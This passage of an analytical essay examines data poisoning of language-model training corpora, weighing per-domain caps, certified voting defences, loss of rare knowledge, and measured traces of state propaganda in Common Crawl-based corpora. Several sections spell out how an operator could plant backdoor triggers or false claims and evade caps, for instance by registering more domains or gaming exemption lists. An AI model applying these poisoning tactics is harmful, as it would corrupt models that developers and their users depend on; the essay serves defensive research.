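Fewer collections are now exposed to tampering by new owners of web domains. Six of the ten have adopted integrity checks, in which the maintainer records a fingerprint of each file and the user's software rejects any file that no longer matches. But three collections published after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints. Text corpora built on Common Crawl were less exposed from the start, because Common Crawl distributes the pages as its crawler saved them. A new domain owner can change what later crawls collect but cannot alter the earlier copies.

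Accounts cost less than domains. Carlini and colleagues showed that short-lived edits to Wikipedia can be preserved permanently in the copies that developers train on. They estimated that a hostile editor could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues put that share at about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus. A cap per web domain would treat all of this text as coming from Wikipedia.

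### Multiplying the cap by the number of names

If a cap allows *c* documents per web domain, an operator needs *N*/*c* domains, rounded up, to supply *N* documents. The columns below use the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish and the two amounts from the agent experiments.

| Cap per web domain | Domains needed for 250 documents | For 2,500 documents | For 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
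| 1 | 250 | 2,500 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 84 | 834 | 166,667 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 25 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 500 |

A cap of 1,000 documents per domain wouldn't stop an operator from supplying all 250 documents from one domain. If the cap were three, the operator would need 84 domains, which at $10 each would raise the annual bill from $10 to $840. But the same cap would also limit every legitimate site to three pages, leaving at most 99 million pages from Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, less than 5% of the total. Developers are unlikely to give up that much text to impose a cost of $840. Measuring the cap in tokens doesn't change the trade-off. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so with a cap of 5,000 tokens per domain the operator would again need 84 domains.

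Networks large enough to get around a per-site cap already exist. Portal Kombat, with at least 190 websites, could supply at least 570 documents under a cap of three per site.

An operator who pays to register more domains to get around a cap still has to get the text into the training data. A crawler has to find each new domain, and it takes few pages from poorly linked ones. The text must then get through filtering and deduplication. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures this process for planted text. Caps also work much better against behaviours that take many documents to train into a model. Even the loose cap of a thousand documents per domain would force an operator with 500,000 documents to maintain 500 domains, which is expensive and harder to hide.

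Under a cap per owner, coordinated contributors would need 84 apparent owners instead of 84 domain names. That is much harder if the developer can verify ownership, but if the developer relies on the ownership details published on each website, making up an owner is as easy as setting up a domain.

### Whether other texts compete

The strength of the objection also depends on what the operator wants the model to learn. If the operator invents a trigger phrase, no other text in the corpus competes with it, so the number of documents containing it probably decides the outcome. A claim about a war or a medicine competes with everything else in the corpus on that subject, so the operator's share of that text may matter more than the number of documents.

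Clean text can even strengthen the effect when the trigger is invented. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these sequences, none of which contained a German word, and the copy still answered in English. But when they added 100,000 ordinary sequences written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The effect disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried when they removed the names from the training examples.

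Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with the German. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. A simple regression model gives the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, as:

L = 1 / (1 + β/n_p + β/(α + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants α and β represent how strongly training resists change. They work like imaginary examples in which the task alone, or the trigger alone, appears without the German. Clarke and colleagues chose α = 50 and β = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. However much clean text the developer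 adds, L cannot exceed 1 / (1 + β/n_p). With β at 1,500, this ceiling is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.06 for 100.

The result comes from fine-tuning two small models and may not carry over to pretraining. Unrelated clean text did not produce the effect in this experiment, and when poisoned examples became extremely rare, more clean text weakened it again. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a developer can always neutralize a backdoor by adding clean data.

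Contested subjects seem to behave differently. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions followed one consistent false rule and made up half of the data, the models generally favored neither version. They favored the false version in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

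Errors without a common pattern had less effect. When the training data contained four different random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, although it made up 20% of the examples. Coordinated contributors who repeat the same falsehood therefore avoid the partial cancelling that weakens separate mistakes. The experiments used formal mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact percentages probably won't hold elsewhere.

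*Layer of Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern when it continued training existing models on text that contradicted known facts. The higher the proportion of such text, the more answers changed from correct to false, though individual answers tended to flip suddenly. Neither experiment fully separates the proportion of false texts from their number, because in a corpus of fixed size, lowering one lowers the other. The runs in *SilentCall* varied the two independently, but no equivalent experiment exists yet for disputed claims.

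Damage to a model's general quality also appears to follow the share. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is approximately:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each model and stage of training. With *a* at 2, the value that smooth mathematical models normally imply, cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, but in every case a smaller share did less harm.

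Whether a cap helps in the invented corpus depends on this distinction. A limit of three documents per web domain leaves the operator with 120 documents but a larger share than before. The cap may help a little against a simple backdoor, which needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. It probably makes matters worse if the operator is spreading a false claim on a disputed question. Adding text by unrelated writers lowers the operator's share but leaves all of its documents in place.

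A cap can also leave a claim uncontested by removing the documents that contradict it. The same limit leaves the archive with only three documents. If the operator contradicts one of the 57 facts that the corpus has lost, the operator's version may be the only one left.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

Certified defences offer a reply to the objection, and they do not require the developer to recognise poisoned text. A certified defence comes with a proof that poisoned documents, whatever they contain, cannot change a given answer unless there are more than a certain number of them. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, the developer divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes the answer that most of the models give. Each document is in only one part, so a poisoned document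 can affect only one model's vote.

Suppose nine models vote, seven for A and two for B. At worst, a poisoned document turns one vote for A into a vote for B. One such document makes the result six to three, and two make it five to four, so A still wins. A third would give B the majority. If n₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up, the answer is safe against at least this many poisoned documents:

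⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is (7 − 2 − 1) / 2, or 2. In Levine and Feizi's tests, at least half of the answers were safe against more than 500 inserted images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small photographs of objects.

To be safe against 250 documents, an answer needs a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. Dividing the data by source reduces this number. If the developer puts everything from one web domain into the same part, that domain can change only one vote, however many documents it has. The certificate then covers a number of domains instead of a number of documents. The table shows the lead that would protect an answer from the operator in the invented corpus.

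| What the developer keeps in one part | Units the operator controls | Lead needed, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | 200 | 401 |
| All documents from a web domain | 40 | 81 |
| All documents from an owner | 1 | 3 |

Easily created identities are still a problem, because every new domain may give the operator another vote. Protection against one source weakens when several act together, as it does in differential privacy. Unlike a cap, though, the method discards no text, so the archive keeps all 60 documents. But only one model is trained on them, and the other models will probably outvote it on facts found only in the archive.

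For language models, dividing the training data severely limits the size of each model. The 13-billion-parameter model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text into 501 parts would give each model about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far too small for a useful assistant. With 81 parts, each model could have about 160 million parameters. Training need not take more compute in total, since each text is still used once, but every answer would require running all the models.

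Voting is also hard to use for long answers, because different models rarely produce the same wording. The models could vote on each token in turn, but the guarantee for the whole answer would fail at the first token where the winning option's lead was too small. The method is therefore better suited to small classifiers with few possible answers, perhaps including those that filter training data.

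Some of this drawback may be unavoidable. In 2022 Wenxiao Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed the lethal dose conjecture, which is that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to perform a task accurately, no method can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. They proved this for several simplified cases but not in general. The ratio arises in voting because each model needs at least *n* examples, so the data can support at most *N*/*n* models, and an attacker who controls about half of them wins the vote. This fits the difference between digits and photographs, since recognising digits takes fewer examples and the data can support more models.

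The conjecture is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents are enough at any scale, even though it implies that the tolerable number should grow with *N*. The conjecture describes the best possible method, whereas they tested ordinary training, which has no mechanism for outweighing a small group of documents.

The conjecture also suggests that subjects with little text are the most vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose a model needs ten clean documents to learn a subject. A corpus of 3,000 documents on it could support 300 voting models, which would withstand up to 149 poisoned documents if they all agreed at first. A corpus of 300 documents could support 30 models and withstand 14. Each of the archive's 60 facts is recorded in only one document, so only one model can learn it, and a single poisoned document may be enough to overturn it.

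## The objection that rare knowledge comes from few sources

Thousands of websites explain how vaccines work, so a developer can cap any one of them without losing the explanation. But a small language may have only a handful of websites, one database may hold all the judgments of a country's courts, and the few people who know how to repair a discontinued machine may all write on the same forum. A cap removes the most text from the largest sources, and where a subject has only one large source, no other text can replace what is lost. Critics conclude that limiting concentration in practice reduces the specialised knowledge in the training data.

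The critics can add that honest sources are the least likely to avoid the limit. An operator who learns of a cap per web domain registers more domains, but an archive's staff have no reason to split it into twenty websites and probably never hear of the cap. This is how the archive in the invented corpus fell from 60 documents to three. How much such a loss matters depends on how much knowledge is concentrated in this way and how much text a model needs to learn it.

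### Languages and subjects with few sources

The clearest figures are for languages. *FineWeb2* examines which web domains supplied the documents for each of the corpus's 1,868 language-script pairs. In 1,320 of them, or about 70%, more than half of the documents came from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible sites accounted for most of this.

A cap per web domain would affect these languages more than their size suggests, because the same few domains serve many of them. All editions of Wikipedia share wikipedia.org, and Bible sites such as jw.org and ebible.org supply text in many small languages. If a developer caps a site with text in 500 languages at 1,000 documents, each language gets two on average. A separate cap for each language would avoid this.

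Still, caps are meant to prevent cases like this, where most of the training data in a language is scripture. A model trained on it is likely to pick up the vocabulary and tone of one kind of text, along with the choices of a few teams of translators. But when little other text exists in the language, a cap reduces the amount of training data without adding variety.

Patents are similarly concentrated. Dodge and colleagues found that patents.google.com supplied more tokens to C4 than any other website, and patents.com was also among the ten largest. A cap on tokens per web domain would therefore cut patents first, even though thousands of inventors and companies wrote them. The patents aren't fully independent, though. More than a tenth came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and machine translation probably produced most of those English versions, so they would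 share any mistakes the software makes repeatedly.

The loss of a concentrated collection can be hard to see in average scores. One experiment in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* replaced C4 with Wikipedia and a collection of books. The score on MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction, rose from 25.78 to 50.93, but the average on SuperGLUE, which includes MultiRC, rose only from 71.36 to 73.24. A developer who capped the books and looked only at the average might conclude that the cap did almost no harm.

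### How often a model has to see a fact

Most things that people write about appear rarely, even in very large corpora. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, searched Dolma for the names in Wikidata5M, a database of people, places and other entities. About two thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% more than 100,000 times.

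Rarity matters because a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if many training documents contain the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The count was rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question. On a second set of questions, people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare ones, which suggests that the rarer questions were not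 simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the original data, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model could seldom answer them either. This partly answers the objection, since a cap cannot remove knowledge that the model would never have acquired.

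The relationship also holds in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to topics with fewer than 50, and checked the details of each reference against databases. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references, from 0 to 1, approximately followed:

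quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. In a simpler linear fit, a topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher. Because publications are only a stand-in for training documents, a developer can't use the formula to predict how much a particular cap would lower the score.

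Experiments with invented facts allow more exact counting. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies and calculated how much information the models stored. An exposure is one presentation of a fact during training, in any wording. The models stored about two bits of information per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about one bit with 100 exposures.

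Adding worthless text to the training data made this worse. With seven tokens of it for each useful one, the capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, while the capacity for facts with 1,000 exposures fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a marker, much like a website's name, at the start of every useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, even though nobody told the models that the marker indicated useful text. A developer might therefore protect some rare knowledge by labelling each document with its web domain, without changing how often training draws on any source.

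These figures describe how much a model can hold, and it may learn a single fact from far fewer exposures. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), which examines training with less precise numbers, found that models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. The paper also shows that damage to rare facts is easy to miss. Using less precise numbers raised the prediction error by 0.67 to 0.85 units for facts with one to four exposures, but by only 0.04 units on an average weighted by how often each fact occurred.

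If these thresholds are roughly right for web text, a cap does the most harm to facts that one source repeats dozens of times. Suppose a forum describes a repair in 50 posts and no other site mentions it. A model would often learn the repair from all 50 posts, but rarely if a cap left only three. By contrast, each of the archive's 60 facts in the invented corpus appears in a single document, so a model that saw each document once would probably learn few of them with or without a cap.

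*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth, and found that models had stored the rare facts almost as often but were worse at recalling them directly. If the same is true of a specialist archive, a cap would remove knowledge that models could have recalled with better questions or more reasoning. However, a Wikipedia page with few readers may not be rare in training data, because other websites copy Wikipedia and many developers add it to their mixtures separately. The finding is therefore weak evidence about an archive that nobody copies.

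### Why a restatement can be worth more than a copy

An exact copy of a document gives its contents more weight, which can be useful, as the results of deduplicating FineWeb across crawls suggest. A restatement also shows the model the same fact in another setting. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper in the biography series, summarises experiments that trained models on invented biographies and then on questions about some of the people. The models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the remaining people when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five versions that differed in wording and sentence order. The gap was much smaller when the practice questions were part of the original training, because models trained that way answered over 85% correctly with a single biography per person.

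A likely explanation is that a model trained on a fact in only one wording can learn to continue that wording without connecting the fact to its subject. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) reproduced the problem in *Facts in Stats*, using very small models and artificial sequences. They placed each fact in one to nine of ten types of sequence, then tested whether the model could supply it in the others. In some versions of the experiment, the model could not recall facts in new types of sequence if they had appeared in too few during training, however long training continued. However, greater variety slowed learning at first.

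Real documents differ in more than wording. A research paper may lead to a tutorial, a forum answer and a textbook chapter, each explaining the findings for a different purpose. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested the value of such texts with 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for an existing model to have seen. They had language models paraphrase each document and explain it in a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations, always with the same number of tokens about the documents, and gave it multiple-choice questions.

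| Added training text | Questions about stated facts | Questions that require inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Replacing some of the repetition with explanations improved answers even to questions about facts that the originals stated word for word. Paraphrases made almost no difference here, and helped only when training processed text in small batches. A model with one billion parameters gained little from the explanations, and larger models gained more. However, a model trained on the explanations alone was worse at completing sentences based on the originals.

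*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar benefit in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on varied examples of a fact were better at applying it and combining it with other facts than models trained repeatedly on one sentence.

Deduplication by meaning is therefore riskier for rare knowledge than removing exact copies, because it may delete the tutorial and keep only the paper. A cap can also remove explanations of a subject if most of them come from the same source. But varied restatements help a model learn false claims as much as true ones. An operator who presents the same falsehood as a news item, a forum answer and a textbook chapter probably teaches it better than one who posts the same text three times, and a developer who keeps restatements to preserve rare knowledge will also keep the operator's.

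### What filters have removed

Rules that look neutral have removed some groups' text far more often than others'. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model and found that the rule had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed pages they sampled fell into clusters of mainly sexual content. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

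Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on samples from a 2024 crawl by counting how many mentions of people each one removed. One widely used word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters that keep pages resembling a trusted collection removed a larger share of mentions of Western men than of Western women. One such filter, modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

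This is evidence by analogy, because these filters remove a page for what it contains, while a cap removes it because its source has supplied too many others. The audits show that a simple rule can affect groups unequally without its developers intending it, but they don't show which groups would lose from a cap. A minority whose writers share one large forum would probably lose text, while one whose writers are spread over many small sites could make up a larger share of the data.

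### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a per-website cap and measured the effect on a model's knowledge of rare facts. The T5 experiments capped datasets, and the work on CLIP capped visual concepts. Kandpal, Deng and their co-authors removed documents based on their subject, regardless of source.

Researchers could run such an experiment with existing tools. They could train otherwise identical small models, as *Dolma* did to test its filters, with no cap and with caps of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 documents per web domain, replacing the removed text with other text so that each model trained on the same number of tokens. To separate the effect of limiting large sources from the effect of having less text on a subject, they would also need a comparison corpus from which they had randomly removed as many documents on each subject as the cap removes. To measure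 rarity, they could follow *LMEnt* (2025), which counts the passages in which a fact's subject and answer appear together, and also record how many web domains those passages come from.

Real questions might not be enough, because a small model knows few rare facts and could score equally poorly under every cap. The researchers could therefore add invented facts to the training data, some in 50 documents on a single website and others in 50 documents on 50 websites. A cap of three would leave three documents about each fact in the first group and all 50 about each fact in the second. If the researchers also planted a false claim on 40 coordinated websites, they could use the same training runs to measure both how well a cap protects the model and how much knowledge the model loses.

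### Exemptions and other remedies

Defenders of caps can reply that a developer need not apply the same limit everywhere. The table shows three adjustments to a cap of three documents in the invented corpus. The assumptions are that the archive has no more than three documents on any one narrow subject, that the operator's four articles cover four narrow subjects, and that the versions of those articles are spread evenly over the operator's 40 web domains.

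| Rule | Operator's share, limit per web domain | Operator's share, limit per owner | Archive's facts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 3 | 74% | 6.5% | 3 |
| Cap of 3, archive exempt | 55% | 2.9% | 60 |
| Cap of 3 for each narrow subject | 67% | 11% | 60 |
| Cap of 3, archive's remaining text used 20 times | 55% | 2.9% | 3 |

**Exempting vetted archives** works best in this example. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a similar approach, in which the team behind BLOOM's training data organised events where language researchers chose web domains to collect. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a milder exemption from quality filtering. The model's developers kept only the best-scoring 10% or 33% of FineWeb2's documents in 20 widely used languages, but sampled the other languages at random.

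Exempting some sources from the cap makes the list of exempt sources a target for manipulation. If the operator gets one website onto the list and moves all 200 documents there, its share returns to 67% even under a cap per owner. It could also buy an expired domain that is still on the list, or contribute to an exempt archive that accepts text from the public. Exempting whole languages would also exempt any large coordinated publisher that uses them, such as state media in Uyghur. The developer would also have to vet sources and judge which deserve trust, which a uniform cap was supposed to avoid.

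**Capping by subject within a source** avoids that judgement. A large reference work keeps a few documents on each of its thousands of subjects, and only a source with many documents on the same subject reaches the limit. But the operator can still evade the cap. Its 40 sites already stay under a limit set per web domain, and it can stay under a limit set per owner by writing about more subjects. The rule also depends on software that assigns documents to subjects. If that software works like the selection for CLIP, where one rare phrase is enough to keep a caption, the operator can add an invented name to every article so that each appears to be the only text on its subject.

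**Capping only contested subjects** would leave the archive uncapped as long as nobody disputes its facts. Some evidence suggests that one-sided data does particular harm where accounts compete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared models' answers with the number of web documents that supported each of two accounts. It reports that models more often recalled only the dominant account as the gap grew, and more often gave both when more documents supported the less common one.

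This remedy would do nothing against a backdoor with an invented trigger, or against a false claim that nobody has yet contradicted. It would also let the operator harm the archive by publishing a few contradictions of its facts. The subject would then count as contested, and the cap would reduce the archive to three documents.

**Repeating scarce text after capping** restores a source's weight but not what the cap deleted. Using the archive's three remaining documents 20 times gives the archive the same share as exempting it from the cap would, but with three facts instead of 60. Repetition is more useful where a developer has kept all of a small source and wants the model to see each fact at least ten times, though even then it may not work. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on a one-billion-parameter model that was trained further on a set of documents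 for 100 passes. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its predictions of the text kept improving. Mixing in other text might have prevented some of this loss of recall. The developer could also have a language model write explanations of the scarce documents, as Lee, Huang and their co-authors did, but any mistakes in them would get extra weight too.

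Repeating text on a subject with few sources gives whoever supplied it more influence over the model, and the lethal dose conjecture suggests that such subjects are already the easiest to poison. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) continued training three models on facts about invented people and varied how often one fact appeared relative to another. All three models' answers shifted towards whatever they had seen more often, though the shift was about ten times as large in one model as in another. If a developer repeats scarce text ten times, an operator who invents a new subject needs to write only 25 documents for the model to see 250. Repeats may influence the model less than separate documents, but they require no extra work from the operator.

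**Leaving rare facts to retrieval** means the model searches a collection of documents when it answers, so a single document may be enough if the search can find it. Kandpal, Deng and their co-authors considered this more promising than larger models. Extrapolating from the BLOOM family, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively from memory. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant training documents, though a mild dependence remained.

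The operator can also publish documents for the search system to find. If a search returned ten documents at random from the uncapped corpus, nearly seven on average would be the operator's, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition in a prompt can outweigh a model's preference for better sources. But a search system can limit each owner to one result per question without deleting anything, so the archive's documents remain available for the questions that only they can answer. Search helps less with small languages, because a model must learn a language in training before it can use documents written in it.

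## What happened to coordinated text in real training corpora

Every document in the invented corpus has a known contributor, but in real training data researchers first have to find the coordinated text. They have mostly used two methods. Some count pages from websites whose owner they know, and others search all websites for passages that match texts of known origin. The results differ widely, and the gap is evidence of how much a limit on websites would miss.

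### State-scripted text on ordinary websites

The most thorough search for matching passages concerns China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news articles that newspapers print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a deduplicated multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl data, for text matching two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, which is news that the state had written or selected. One collection holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

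*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a web page that accompanies the study, describes the matching. A program split each of the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX into words and listed every sequence of five words. It then compared this list with the lists for the articles in the two collections, using cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, the similarity is:

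cos(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. The program counted a document as a match if its most similar article scored at least 0.2.

Two 500-word documents reach the 0.2 threshold if they share about 100 of their 496 five-word sequences. The threshold has to be low because a web page usually contains other text besides the article. A 2,000-word page that includes a complete 500-word article has a similarity of only 0.50 to the article alone. People who compared matched pairs generally suspected that parts of one text were copied from the other, or that parts of both were copied from a third.

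The program found more than 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for meetings of the party's Central Committee. The proportion for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

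Only about 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. Waight and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to scripted and standardised language spreading across the Chinese internet. A match doesn't show that a page's owner agrees with the text, since some pages may quote it to criticise it. But the count probably misses a good deal, because the two collections cover only part of what the state writes or influences.

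The study also reports that 1.65% of documents have a web address belonging to a Chinese government or court website, whatever their text. At most about one in eight of these documents can be a match, because government and news sites together supplied only 12% of the matches, or about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents. This estimate is rough because part of CulturaX lacks reliable addresses.

Counting by website gives a much lower share of state-written text than matching the text itself. Li and colleagues found that known state media outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2, about an eighth of the proportion of matches in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different lists of outlets, but we would expect a gap in this direction if most state-written text appears on websites that nobody lists as state media.

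### What each practice would have caught

Waight and colleagues did not test caps, deduplication or independence weighting. Their counts nevertheless allow a rough inference about each.

A cap per web domain would probably have removed few of the matches. Removing every match on known government and news sites would still have left about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million. A cap would remove only some of the text on those sites, though it might also remove matches on other large sites, such as commercial portals. A few portals could hold many of the remaining 88%, but the study does not report how those matches were spread across websites.

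These documents had survived deduplication, which CulturaX's compilers applied before the search. The matching threshold helps explain why. Two documents of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.2 have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11, and MinHash with FineWeb2's settings would pair them less than once in a million times. Even the 2,000-word page that reprints a whole article has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.25 with the original, so MinHash would pair the two about 0.02% of the time. Deleting repeated passages would work much better because it doesn't depend on the surrounding text, but it would still miss reworded versions.

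Deduplication is more effective against repeated crawls of the same page. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy from each web address, the number of English state media articles in their data fell from 79 million to 21 million, while the number in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million. In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical, and the others differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. Because this rule compares addresses, it keeps copies of an article that other websites have reprinted.

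Counting each origin once would have removed far more, but how much more depends on what counts as an origin. The two collections hold 729,566 articles. If each article were a separate origin, and all the documents matching it counted as one, the share would fall from 1.64% to at most 0.39%. Many of the newspaper articles come from the same scripts, so the true figure would be lower. If the developer treated the Chinese state as the single origin of every article, the share would fall almost to zero.

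| Practice (inferred, not tested) | Share of Chinese documents that remains |
|---|---|
| Deduplication, as already applied | 1.64% |
| Removing every match on known government and news sites | about 1.4% |
| One document's weight per original article | at most 0.39% |
| One document's weight for the state as a whole | almost 0% |

Origin counting does so well here because the researchers had the original articles. A developer without them could still group pages that share passages, but could not tell whether those passages came from a government script or from a widely quoted law or poem. Many of the matched pages probably also contain independent text, which would lose weight along with the copied passages.

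### Being crawled is not being trained on

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, counted pages from known influence operations in Common Crawl's archives. These operations include the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites that VIGINUM calls Portal Kombat. The archives held 37 articles from the network's main English-language website in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Archived pages do not necessarily end up in a model's training data.

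DFRLab concludes that so much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count of 40,000 pages alone doesn't justify that confidence, because the audit does not establish how many of them would pass a developer's filters or how much other text a model would be trained on alongside them.

A cap of 1,000 documents per domain would remove 39,000 of this website's 40,000 pages, since they are all on one domain. But if each of the network's 190 or more websites reached the cap, together they could still supply at least 190,000 documents.

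To test whether archived text had reached a model, the researchers gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued in the original words. Most of the Pravda articles were too recent for this test, because the model's training data ends in December 2023. But the model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during the year. Deduplication across crawls would have reduced those copies to one and probably made verbatim recall much less likely.

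The test had a different result for Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's website Reliable Russian News during 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered the pages out before training, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since recall rises steeply with the number of copies. A count of archived pages is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on them.

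Sometimes the archive includes a website but not its articles. DFRLab found many websites from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, but the archived copies it checked contained no articles. Paid press releases on the same websites did reach the model, which reproduced one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.

Waight and colleagues ran a more controlled memorisation test on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training data is secret. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and 993 phrases typical of CulturaX in general. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the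 ordinary phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were also harder to guess from the words alone. The state phrases were therefore probably in the training data, but the test can't show which websites they came from or how often they appeared.

### Comments on other people's pages

A contributor without a website can still get text into a training corpus by commenting on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a planted comment would end up in one. The researchers used archived pages from a late 2025 crawl, so they didn't post anything on real websites. They replaced the existing comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then applied the text extraction and filters that Olmo 3's developers had used.

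| Stage | Proportion that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |

The filtering stage combines three filters. General rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three stages in the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment into the corpus:

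0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

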